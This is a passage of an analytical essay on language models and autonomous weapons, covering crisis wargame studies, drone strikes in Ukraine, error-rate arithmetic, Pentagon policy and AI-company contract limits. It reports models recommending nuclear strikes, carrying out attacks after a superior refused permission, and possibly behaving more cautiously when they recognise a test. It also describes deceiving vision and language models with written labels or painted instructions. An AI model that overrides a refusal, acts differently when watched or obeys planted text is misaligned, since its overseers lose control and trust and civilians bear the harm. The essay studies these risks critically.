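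Xu and colleagues favour an explanation based on training. Developers train models to be helpful, which often means completing the task, and to avoid harm. If helpfulness outweighs harm avoidance when the two conflict, a model may launch a strike because it appears to solve the problem in the prompt. Payne proposes almost the reverse for GPT-5.2, whose restraint in games without deadlines may have come from training on human ratings that favour harmless answers.

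In the 2024 wargames, the most violent of the five models was a version of GPT-4 that had not gone through the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. This suggests that task training is not the only cause. Separating these explanations would require training the same model in two ways and comparing the results, which none of these studies did.

Part of the variation is chance. All five runs of a prompt agreed in only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts that Jensen and colleagues used. This sounds worse than it is. A model that gave its usual answer 85 per cent of the time would agree with itself five times in a row about 44 per cent of the time:

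$$0.85^5 \approx 0.44$$

In 24 per cent of prompts, however, the five runs included both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. The researchers had set the temperature at 1 and shuffled the order of the options, both of which could add variation. Consistent answers aren't necessarily more restrained. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models and also recommended using nuclear weapons most often. Rewording prompts can also change models' decisions, as Aryan Shrivastava and colleagues found in military crisis simulations in 2024.

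### Games, tests and human players

An obvious objection is that nothing is at stake in a simulation. People launch nuclear weapons in strategy games when that wins the game, but that doesn't show they would do so in office. Touchent's set-up is especially open to this criticism. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, and all nine took part only after Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game.

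A model cannot always tell a game from a real order, which weakens the objection. It sees only text and perhaps images in both cases, so someone who wanted help with a real attack could present the attack as a game. A model that refuses a direct request for help but makes the equivalent move in a game offers limited protection against such a person.

Models may also recognise a test and behave better because of it. Chupilkin's result supports this concern, although the added sentence was unusually blunt and the experiment doesn't show that any model was deceiving anyone. If a model can tell that an army is testing its safety, it may show more restraint in the test than it will in use. Recognising an artificial situation can also have the opposite effect, because a model that treats the scenario as a game may be more aggressive than usual.

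Humans escalate too, and most of these studies have no human players to compare with the models. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), however, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The game had no nuclear options. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed significantly with the scenario. Payne adds that the models failed to represent meaningful differences between opponents. The experts had nothing at stake either, so the lack of stakes alone doesn't explain the gap. The models were from 2024 or earlier, and it is unclear how newer ones would compare.

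History is a poor substitute for a human baseline. Payne notes that nuclear use in the tournament was remarkably frequent by historical standards. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but the tournament's rules awarded territory for escalating, which real leaders have not experienced. Jensen and colleagues left out a human comparison partly because experts disagree so much that the study would have needed answers from a wide range of people.

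Prompts can reduce escalation as well as increase it. Chupilkin's sentence lowered willingness to go to war in every model, and reasoning in Japanese made Claude Sonnet far less likely to launch. A developer could put such instructions in every prompt, but wording that works on one model may do nothing for another. Some models, for example, launched in every language. Instructions can also backfire. When Touchent told Claude Sonnet to analyse the situation carefully and write out its reasoning in English, with no other change, its launch rate rose from 40 to 93 per cent.

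### One truck instead of a war

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. A language model is more likely to help decide whether to destroy a single truck. That decision differs from those in strategic games, where the model is usually given the facts and has to choose what to do. When Drinkall's models attacked a refugee camp, for example, the option was labelled as a refugee camp. A drone has to identify its target from sensor data, and it may get this wrong.

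A model that would never knowingly choose to bomb a school could still have recommended the strike on the school in Minab, because the target database listed the site as part of a naval compound.

A short calculation separates the two kinds of failure. Let $u$ be the share of civilian objects that a system mistakes for military targets, and suppose it attacks all of these. Let $v$ be the share of correctly identified civilian objects that it attacks anyway. The share of civilian objects it attacks is then

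$$W = u + (1-u)\,v$$

Suppose the system misidentifies 5 per cent of civilian objects ($u$) and knowingly attacks 1 per cent of the rest ($v$). It would attack about 6 per cent of them. Training it to refuse every recognised civilian target would lower this only to 5 per cent, while improving identification so that $u$ fell to 1 per cent would lower it to about 2 per cent. These numbers are invented, and refusal training would help more with a model that often attacked civilians knowingly. Drinkall's study is relevant to $v$, but none of the wargames measures $u$.

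Some findings from the games apply to a single strike. If the same report about a truck can lead to "attack" in one run and "wait" in the next, the driver's life depends partly on chance. Wording also matters, so a commander who adds "we have two minutes" may get a different recommendation from one who doesn't. The experiments by Xu and colleagues, in which models acted after a superior had refused permission, may be the most relevant to a drone whose operator can only object.

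The models that armies use could behave differently from those in these experiments, most of which tested publicly available general models. Companies such as Scout AI retrain their models to stop refusing military orders. That retraining might make a model more consistent in its assigned role, or remove some of the reluctance that these studies measured.

A test closer to a drone strike would use video instead of a written scenario. Researchers could show a model many trucks, some carrying ammunition and others flour, and repeat each scene with the order worded differently. They would record how often the model attacked the wrong truck, asked for another look, or carried on after a commander had said no.

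## The case for striking without human approval

Most arguments for striking without human approval are practical. For example, an army may prefer a drone that sometimes picks the wrong truck to one that never reaches its target. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) sums up the advantages that armed forces cite as speed, scale and survivability. The humanitarian argument is that machines could kill fewer civilians than frightened and exhausted soldiers do.

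### When the link to the operator fails

To approve a strike, an operator needs video from the drone and a way to send back an answer. A jammer can block both by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. Defenders often put jammers close to whatever they want to protect, so the link tends to fail late in the flight, when the operator has to decide. If the drone must wait for approval, it then can't attack, and a target such as an artillery gun can keep firing.

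But a drone can get through jamming without choosing its own target. The operator can pick the target while the link still works and let software guide the drone over the last stretch, as in Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that machine vision had until then been used on a large scale only for this last stage. Some drones in Ukraine also trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio noise can't affect, but the cable limits their range.

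Neither method helps if the target is beyond the cable's reach and the operator can't find it before the link fails. This may be true of a rocket launcher that changes position every hour, 40 kilometres behind the front. An army that insists on approval might have to let it go, and the deaths its rockets then cause are a real drawback of the human check. Whether a drone should hunt for the launcher on its own depends largely on what else is on the roads there.

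### Seconds to react

If a ship's radar detects a missile 15 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, the missile will arrive in 50 seconds. If the crew takes 20 seconds to decide, it will have covered 6 kilometres. When several missiles arrive together, nobody can consider them one by one, which is why the Phalanx gun has an automatic mode.

This argument is strongest for defence against missiles and drones. The target usually has nobody on board, and a crew can switch on the automatic mode when it expects an attack and switch it off afterwards. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, firmly opposes autonomous weapons in ground combat but grants that they may work at high altitude or over open ocean, where sensors have little else to confuse with the target. Such confusion can still happen in the air, as it did when Patriot missiles killed airmen in 2003.

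People have more time to decide whether to strike a truck on a road. At 60 kilometres an hour it moves about 330 metres in 20 seconds, and a drone can follow it while someone looks at the picture. Even some fast defensive work may leave time for a human check. According to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, Ukrainian interceptor drones with AI assistance succeed up to 95 per cent of the time and account for nearly 30 per cent of aerial kills. The defence ministry's rules require a person to verify targets in the final stage of interception. If crews follow those rules, the interceptors are useful even with a human check.

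### One operator and 300 drones

Suppose 300 drones each find a possible target within the same ten minutes. One reviewer who spent a minute on each target would need five hours, and most of the targets would have moved by then.

Thirty reviewers could do the same work in ten minutes. CSIS counted three to six crew members for each small strike drone in Ukraine, so 300 drones would need 900 to 1,800 people. An army could automate nearly all the flying and searching, have a person decide on every target, and still cut most of those jobs. The scale of drone warfare is a good reason to automate many of the crew's jobs, but not a particular reason to automate approval.

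However, the reviewers would need working links to all 300 drones. Jamming can cut those links and so remove the easiest answer to the problem of scale, which makes the two arguments stronger together. A minute per target is also too little if the reviewer has to find old satellite images or call another headquarters.

### Fear, fatigue and Arkin's argument

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that machines might eventually follow the law of war better than soldiers. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so its designers can make it wait when it isn't sure whether an approaching person is armed, while a soldier may shoot first out of fear. It also doesn't get tired or want revenge for a dead friend. Arkin cited a US Army survey from Iraq in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians or needlessly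 damaging their property.

Arkin also designed an "ethical governor", software that sits between a robot's decision and its weapon. It blocks an attack unless at least one rule requires the attack and no rule forbids it. But the rules rely on labels from other software, such as "tank" or "school", so a false record like the one in Minab could get past the governor.

The comparison with a frightened soldier is also weaker for drones than it seems. A drone operator in a bunker some way from the target is already much safer than a soldier facing an armed stranger, so the operator can wait too. The benefit comes from keeping people away from the danger, which an army can do without giving up human approval. Operators do get tired and angry, but that is a better argument for shorter shifts and a second reviewer than for removing the reviewer.

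Ramos gives an example of the kind of error Arkin had in mind. In August 2009 he was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and machine-gun team reported seeing movement. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded.

Fatigue may have contributed, but Ramos writes that every input he had supported the same conclusion. A robot with the same inputs might well have fired too. He thinks software that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He wants machines to inform such decisions without making them.

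Ramos goes further, arguing that AI "structurally cannot" replace human judgment in close combat because it matches patterns and doesn't infer what people intend. No one can currently prove a claim that strong. Robotaxis already handle many unpredictable pedestrians and, on average, injure fewer people than human drivers do. But fighters disguise themselves to deceive their enemy, a problem robotaxis don't usually face with pedestrians. Ramos's example of a child crouching by a road, who could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, is difficult for a person to judge too.

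Arkin's claim was about what machines might achieve, and he supported a moratorium on autonomous weapons until they met the legal standard. An army that cites him to support a particular drone would need test results showing that the drone makes fewer wrongful attacks than its soldiers.

### If the other side goes first

An army that keeps the human check might lose to an opponent that drops it. Strategists would call this a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each side scores 3 if both keep the check and 2 if both drop it. If only one drops it, that side scores 4 and the other scores 1. Each side then does better by dropping the check whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3 by keeping it.

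McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting completely. Small Wars Journal warns that commanders on the ground could come to see this as a practical necessity before anyone formally approves it. If both sides automate their responses, fighting could also escalate too fast for anyone to calm it down, much as trading programs can crash a market in minutes.

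Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat will use whatever means it can. This is plausible, but countries face a dilemma only if removing human approval brings a military advantage. A drone that wastes half its explosives on the wrong objects may not be worth copying. The defender's best response may be more interceptors, which work whether or not the attacking drone has a pilot.

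An agreement could also change the scores by penalizing whichever side goes first, but inspectors would find it hard to tell whether a drone's software required human approval to strike. Common Dreams reports that human rights groups pressed governments to start treaty negotiations at a November 2026 conference.

### Two strikes in Ukraine

In June 2026, New Scientist reported that ten quadcopters had killed soldiers near Bakhmut two years earlier with nobody selecting the targets, according to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. People programmed the drones before launch, then had no link to them and no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Operators later flew other drones into the area and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, and one truck".

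UNITED24 Media describes Kokhanovskyy's statements as the only evidence for these deaths, and Kyiv has not confirmed them. A developer has a commercial reason to make his industry's drones sound impressive, but the defence ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation, so the government has a reason to stay quiet even if the story is true. A count of what the drones hit is also weak evidence of their accuracy, because several may have struck the same truck and others may have found nothing.

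The evidence for the second case is better. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, operators had sent the drone to that station, and its software then chose a target there by itself, probably propane tanks.

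Ukrainian investigators had several reasons for thinking so. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and the group of about six that attacked together sent no radio signals. This shows that nobody was steering them, but a drone could also fly without sending signals to coordinates that someone had entered before launch. More importantly, the small Nvidia computers inside weren't encrypted, and investigators found pictures of the terrain for navigation and code that showed which kinds of object the software was built to detect.

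Nearly all of this comes from the Ukrainian side. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed that they were its Jetson Orin modules, which cost a few hundred dollars. But Meduza points out that the New York Times article didn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

If the investigators are right, the software's choice of target didn't directly cause the deaths. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. Better recognition of propane tanks would not have saved them. A pilot might have steered around the building, but people had already decided to attack a petrol station in a city. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, asks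 who intended these deaths, since the operators had selected "a target category, not a victim". The operators had also selected the place, which makes their responsibility easier to see than if the drone had been able to search the whole city.

The Zaporizhzhia drone used image recognition. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, describes the code in the wreckage as object-recognition software. IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* explains that developers typically train such systems on thousands of images of broad categories, such as "military truck" or "person". Kokhanovskyy's account of drones that attack whatever they see also fits image recognition, although the exact software isn't public. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that a language model took part in either strike.

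### Twenty targets among a thousand objects

A recogniser can sound accurate even when about half the strikes based on it are wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drones search a district containing 1,000 vehicles and other objects, 20 of them military. The recogniser finds 95 per cent of the military objects and wrongly flags only 2 per cent of the others. It flags 19 military objects and about 20 civilian ones (2 per cent of 980). If the drones attack everything it flags, about 51 per cent of their strikes are on civilian objects.

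The general formula for the share of wrong strikes is

$$E = \frac{(1-b)f}{bs + (1-b)f}$$

where $b$ is the share of objects that are military, $s$ is the share of military objects the recogniser finds, and $f$ is the share of other objects it wrongly flags. Because $b$ is only 2 per cent here, a small error rate applies to a very large number of civilian objects. Petrov's alarm was hard to believe for the same reason. To bring the share of wrong strikes down to 5 per cent, the developers would have to cut false alarms from 2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

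The same recogniser could also scan a stretch of front that all civilians have left, with 20 military vehicles and 20 burnt-out wrecks. It would still flag 19 of the military vehicles, but only 0.4 wrecks on average. About 2 per cent of its strikes would hit wrecks, which would waste drones but kill no one.

A maker that advertises "95 per cent detection" has therefore told a buyer almost nothing about how many civilians the weapon would kill. In the crowded district, a reviewer who caught nine in ten false alarms would cut wrong strikes from about 20 to 2. In the empty area, the same reviewer would mainly prevent drones from being wasted on false alarms.

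### Limits set before launch

Much of the case for autonomy still holds if people restrict the weapon in advance. They can limit it to targets that are military by their nature, such as tanks or radars, and exclude cars and people. They can also keep it inside a marked area, give it a short time to search and cap the number of attacks.

Time matters because each new vehicle that comes past is another chance of a false alarm. If 30 civilian cars an hour use a road and the recogniser wrongly flags 2 per cent of them, a two-hour search produces 1.2 false alarms on average:

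$$30 \times 2 \times 0.02 = 1.2$$

A ten-minute search produces 0.1. A landmine has no such time limit, so although it stays in one place, it may still explode under a farmer decades later.

Limits depend on information that can go out of date. A family may return to an empty village after the drone has taken off, and a drone with no link can't receive a warning. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that once a drone has lost contact, people's responsibility can be judged only by what they entered before launch. A boundary also works only if the drone can determine its own position. Where jamming blocks satellite navigation, some drones compare the ground below with stored pictures, which may no longer match after snow or bomb damage.

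Even an area without civilians can contain people the law protects from attack, such as soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, the drones near Bakhmut were confined to a limited area but attacked everything they saw in it, and they might have killed a soldier with raised hands. Restricting a weapon to empty vehicles or incoming missiles avoids much of this problem, but it also rules out many of the attacks an army would want to make.

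Commanders can check before launch that the limits are sensible, but they may be unable to check afterwards that the drone kept to them. Small Wars Journal notes that an attack without a data link may leave no operator logs or video. An army could store the drone's images on board, but an attack drone's explosion may destroy them. Operators can send a second drone to film the result, as they reportedly did near Bakhmut, but the footage shows only what the first drone hit, not why it attacked that target.

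### What a language model would add

A narrow recogniser chooses targets from a fixed list of categories. If its developers never trained it on rocket launchers, a commander can't add them by typing the words. A language model that accepts images could take a much more flexible order, such as "look for a launcher under camouflage netting, and don't attack if anyone is standing near it". It could also check the picture against a recent patrol report that a village was no longer empty. In principle it could recognise surrender from what people are doing, even if nobody had created a category for it.

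These advantages matter when the link is down, because the drone must then handle situations nobody foresaw. But an army may also respond to them by writing fewer limits and relying on the model's judgment. The model would have to interpret "near", and it may do so differently each time it sees the same scene. There are also far more possible orders to test than categories on a list.

A model that can read can also be deceived by writing. In 2021 OpenAI researchers put a paper label with the word "iPod" on an apple, and their image model CLIP identified the apple as an iPod. CLIP matches pictures with words, but the same kind of trick might work on a language model that gives orders. An enemy could paint a false description on the roof of a truck or try to write instructions that the model would follow.

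In the unfinished Russian swarm that freelancers programmed with Claude, a small language model decides whether to attack, but a separate vision system identifies what is in view. Tom's Hardware reports that the developers trained the vision system on Ukrainian combat footage, and that the software could select people as targets. If the vision system mislabels a farmer as a soldier and the language model receives only that label, the language model's reasoning can't correct the mistake.

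A more cautious design would let the language model cancel an attack but never start one. Suppose that, of the 39 or so objects the recogniser flagged in the crowded district, the model rejects 90 per cent of the false alarms and 5 per cent of the real targets. The drones would then make about 18 correct strikes and 2 wrong ones, without a radio link. But both systems would use the same pictures, so they might make the same mistakes. If half of the false alarms misled both systems, and the model still rejected 90 per cent of the rest, there would be about 11 wrong strikes alongside the 18 correct ones. These figures are also invented, and an army would have to measure how often the two systems made the same mistake before relying on this design.

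## Contracts, policy and law on machine decisions to kill

Directive 3000.09, the main U.S. Department of Defense policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each strike, although officials sometimes describe it as if it did. The directive, last revised in January 2023, doesn't define "appropriate", and much of the argument in 2026 has been about when a person has to exercise that judgment and who decides this.

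### Directive 3000.09

A commander can exercise the required judgment before launch. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, quoted in *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), explains that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. Suppose a commander studies a road, concludes that only army trucks use it at night, and sends a drone to attack any truck there between 2:00 and 2:30 a.m. If the drone has passed the required reviews, this could comply with the directive even though nobody looks at the truck before the drone strikes.

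People inside the Pentagon have wrongly said for years that its policy requires a human in the loop. In 2021 a colonel who worked on counter-drone weapons said that policy required a person to authorise the engagement, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrected him. In 2026 a defence official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive's 2023 text does not require this, and a senator who believed the official might see no need to legislate.

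The directive does require a review of the weapon. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the armed forces use them. They check that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it, that operators can understand its controls and switch functions off, and that lawyers have reviewed it. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request the operator's input.

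This review differs from a commander's approval. In the earlier formula for wrongful harm, a review can lower the error rate, while a person who examines each strike lowers the share of errors that get through. Reviewers can run thousands of tests, which an officer with 20 seconds can't, but they can't see what happens at the time of a later strike, such as a school bus turning on to the road. The directive sets no numerical limit on errors. It calls for "acceptable levels" of unintended attacks and adds that this doesn't mean avoiding risk by never firing.

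Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that fire at objects rather than people to defend a crewed ship or a base against sudden attacks. The Phalanx gun fits the description of such a supervised system. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in "cases of urgent military need". According to Basumallik and colleagues, the defence law for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days, with its reasons and how long it expects the waiver to last, but doesn't require a new notice if the waiver lasts longer than expected.

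The reviews also start fairly late. The directive binds the department but not companies, and tests and experiments don't count as using a weapon. Scout AI could therefore blow up a truck in California before either review of its software had started.

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of these weapons. The Harvard Human Rights Clinic objected that it leaves the "appropriate level" of judgment unclear. The clinic also found that nobody appeared to have used the review process, though the lack of transparency made it hard to be sure. If no weapon has gone through the process, its wording alone can't show how strict it is.

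### An overdue revision and an unfinished bill

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). No revised text was publicly known by early December, though the department may have finished one without publishing it.

The memorandum calls for AI that is "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. A drone would meet that definition if a supervisor could watch it and call it off, and arguably also if an engineer could only study last week's strikes and correct the software. The memorandum holds commanders responsible for how their forces use AI, but it doesn't require anyone to approve a strike.

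Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS that taking people out of the kill chain makes it easier to kill and therefore easier to go to war. His Republican colleague Mike Rounds worried more that any policy would be out of date in six months. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's directive, said he was less concerned about a new version because he trusts the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons. He still wants Congress to write the central role of people into law, which the Pentagon can't change by itself as it can a directive.

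Congress has two drafts, both part of the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version, approved on 10 June, keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also require weapons to allow human supervision, include a way to stop an attack and a fallback to manual control, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

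If officials read those requirements strictly, the Senate text would be tougher than the directive. A drone beyond radio range can't be supervised or stopped, so it might not qualify, even though the military case is strongest for such drones. A supervised weapon could still attack without approval, because its operator would only monitor it and step in to stop it if needed.

The record-keeping rule would help investigators, who may now have nothing to examine after an attack drone destroys itself. A language model could record its "logic" by writing out its reasons for targeting a truck, but research on ReAct prompting has raised doubts about whether such text explains what the model does. The inputs, the model version and the command the model issued would be more dependable evidence.

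The Senate version would also create a database of failures and near misses, and would forbid the use of AI for a decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand separately proposed a ban on AI helping to choose nuclear targets, which the Senate version does not include. Much of the testing would be done by a Pentagon office whose budget the administration has asked Congress to cut by two thirds.

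The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon and gives it a year to revise the directive, but it covers more systems. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that it would require guidelines for AI that recommends or "materially influences" decisions about force, including software that develops targets or matches weapons to them. The current directive excludes systems that aren't weapons. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called the extension a "big change". He thinks human planning teams have built-in checks because their members have different expertise, whereas it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its plan.

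Maven and the planning half of an orchestrator would be obvious candidates for such guidelines. William Bender, a retired Air Force general, supported oversight of these systems but warned that Congress might be slow to loosen the rules as the software improves.

None of this is law yet. In mid-November the two chambers still had to negotiate a common text. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain, with Democrats about to take control of both chambers and a dispute over total defence spending unresolved.

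### Two ways to write a limit

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Department of Defense, whose secondary name is the Department of War, to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic would not give up two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive set them out on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026).

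Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". He wrote that they "may prove critical" for national defence, and he didn't object to them in principle. His main objection was that current models are too unreliable to power them. He added that the weapons need safeguards that don't yet exist, and that the Pentagon had not accepted his offer of joint research to make the models more reliable.

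This limit is a judgment about current technology, so the reason for it disappears if models improve enough. Amodei didn't say what error rate would be acceptable or what test would establish it. Just Security points out that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning. The limit also covers only weapons that take humans out of the loop "entirely", which excludes a drone that attacks by itself while somebody watches a screen. Anthropic reportedly relied on that distinction in its drone-swarm bid.

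OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the day after Amodei's statement. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists a "red line" against using the company's technology to direct autonomous weapons. The published contract language is narrower, allowing use for all lawful purposes and forbidding the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

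| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What the wording rules out | Weapons that select and attack targets with no human in the loop at all | Independent direction of autonomous weapons where a rule requires human control |
| What the limit rests on | The company's view that models are too unreliable today | Existing law and policy, backed by OpenAI's own technical controls |
| What it leaves open | Weapons with some human role, and full autonomy once models are good enough | Weapons for which no rule requires human control |

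OpenAI's clause applies only where another rule requires human control. Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment, which a commander can exercise before launch. If no other rule requires more, the clause alone would not stop a model from directing an autonomous weapon that had passed its reviews. The word "independently" narrows the clause further, because the Pentagon could argue that a model with a supervisor isn't acting independently.

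In response to the worry that the government might relax its policies, OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they exist today. In the published extract, however, the directive's 2023 date appears in a sentence about testing, not in the sentence about human control. Unpublished parts of the contract may fix which version of the rules applies to both.

### Why a server can still command a drone

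Besides the clause, OpenAI relies on running its models only in the cloud (on remote servers) and not supplying them for "edge" devices, such as a computer on board a drone. The company argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on such a device.

That is true of a drone that must choose its target after losing its link, but not of autonomous weapons in general. The Pentagon defines them by whether an operator has to do anything further, regardless of how far the weapon is from the computer.

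Suppose three drones circle over a town and send pictures to a server. A language model there compares the pictures with a commander's order, picks a truck and returns the number that the drone's tracking software assigned to the truck. If the pictures take one second to arrive, the model needs six seconds and the reply takes another second, a truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour will have gone about 130 metres. The delay hardly matters, because the tracker has kept the truck in view and can steer the drone into it, so a model that is too slow to fly the drone can still choose whom it kills.

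Running the model in the cloud offers real protection. A jammer can cut the connection and take the model out of the attack. OpenAI can also monitor incoming requests and run and update classifiers (programs that label a request as allowed or forbidden). It also has engineers with security clearances working alongside the government. But in the example, the request might be only to pick which of five vehicles best matches a description, and an analyst writing a report could send the same request. To tell the two uses apart, OpenAI would have to know whether the answer goes to a person's screen or straight to a drone, which the text of the request may not reveal.

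The rule also covers only the models OpenAI supplies under this agreement. Anyone who has downloaded the open-source model that OpenAI's partners included in their swarm bids can run it on their own computer.

### The Pentagon against Anthropic

The Pentagon's case for "any lawful use" starts from the argument that the law should set a weapon's limits, rather than a supplier's terms of service, because Congress and the president answer to voters and a software company doesn't. Amodei accepted part of this, writing that the department makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. CSIS researchers made a related argument in their paper on orchestration software, saying the military should own it so that no chief executive's decision can interrupt it.

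Hegseth also argued for speed. In his January strategy, as quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An officer facing a well-armed opponent might agree, but civilians in other countries would also bear the risk of imperfect alignment in a weapon, and Hegseth doesn't weigh the risk to them separately in that sentence.

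According to Amodei, the Pentagon threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems, declare it a "supply chain risk", and force it to drop its safeguards under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. Amodei called the last two threats contradictory, since the risk label implied that Claude was a danger and using the Act implied that it was essential. The two can be consistent, because a part that an army can't do without is also a risk if the supplier might withhold it. It is harder to explain why cancelling the contract wouldn't have been enough, given that Anthropic offered to help move the work to another company.

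In March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which no administration had done to an American company before. Anthropic challenged both designations and has so far won one case and lost the other. In August San Francisco judge Rita Lin struck down one designation and found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

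On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to the Reuters story *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) in Defense News. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause important operations to fail. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering options including asking the full court to hear the case. The designation keeps the company out of military contracts, which Anthropic says has cost it billions of dollars.

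Katsas's worry has some basis, since the best-known models tend to refuse military commands. But those refusals come from training, and a contract clause can't make a model stop working in the middle of a battle. If the customer breaks a clause, the company has grounds to complain or to leave. A court could reasonably fear both a model's refusal and the company's departure, but the remedy for the first is to test for unexpected refusals, and for the second to agree on a notice period.

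In both cases, the judges were deciding what the government may do to a supplier that says a language model is not reliable enough to choose targets. Neither ruling depended on whether the supplier was right about that.

The June memorandum extends the Pentagon's position to every supplier. Agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, with exceptions of up to a year. This could cause trouble for OpenAI, whose contract gives it "full discretion" over its safety software, because a commander might see a classifier's rejection of a request at a bad moment as much like the interference the memorandum forbids.

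### The law that already applies

The laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, including a drone that a language model directs, just as they apply to a missile or a rifle. The main rules on attacks are in the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts its basic principles as binding.

Distinction, the rule against attacking civilians and civilian objects, requires someone to have good grounds for thinking that a truck carries ammunition and not flour before it is attacked. Proportionality, the rule against excessive civilian harm, might allow an attack on an ammunition truck that risks breaking windows in an empty warehouse, but not one that would kill the passengers of a full bus. The duty to take precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that reduce civilian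 harm, and to call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target isn't military.

No treaty provision states that a human must approve each strike. Defenders of autonomous weapons conclude that a machine may carry out an attack as long as the result satisfies the rules. Critics answer that the rules refer to people who plan and decide, and that a person is meant to weigh lives against military advantage. Both sides agree that commanders can't hand their duties to the software, but they disagree about how much a commander can decide in advance.

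A commander's judgment becomes less reliable as more time passes before the strike. Once a drone has lost its link, nobody can fulfil the duty to call off the strike unless the drone's software can detect that circumstances have changed.

### Reviewing something that keeps changing

The 1977 protocol also requires states to check whether using a new weapon would break the law in some or all circumstances. The Pentagon's directive requires a preliminary legal review before development and a full one before the weapon enters service. Reviewers can measure an artillery shell's blast and accuracy, and the shell will behave in much the same way ten years later.

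A general-purpose language model has no such fixed behaviour to review. Its developer may replace it with a new version, an officer may reword the standing instructions in its prompt, an engineer may connect another sensor, and its memory of earlier missions may grow. In the crisis simulations, changing the set-up turned GPT-5.2 from cautious to ready to launch, so a lawyer who had seen only the cautious results would have approved the model without knowing that it could behave this way.

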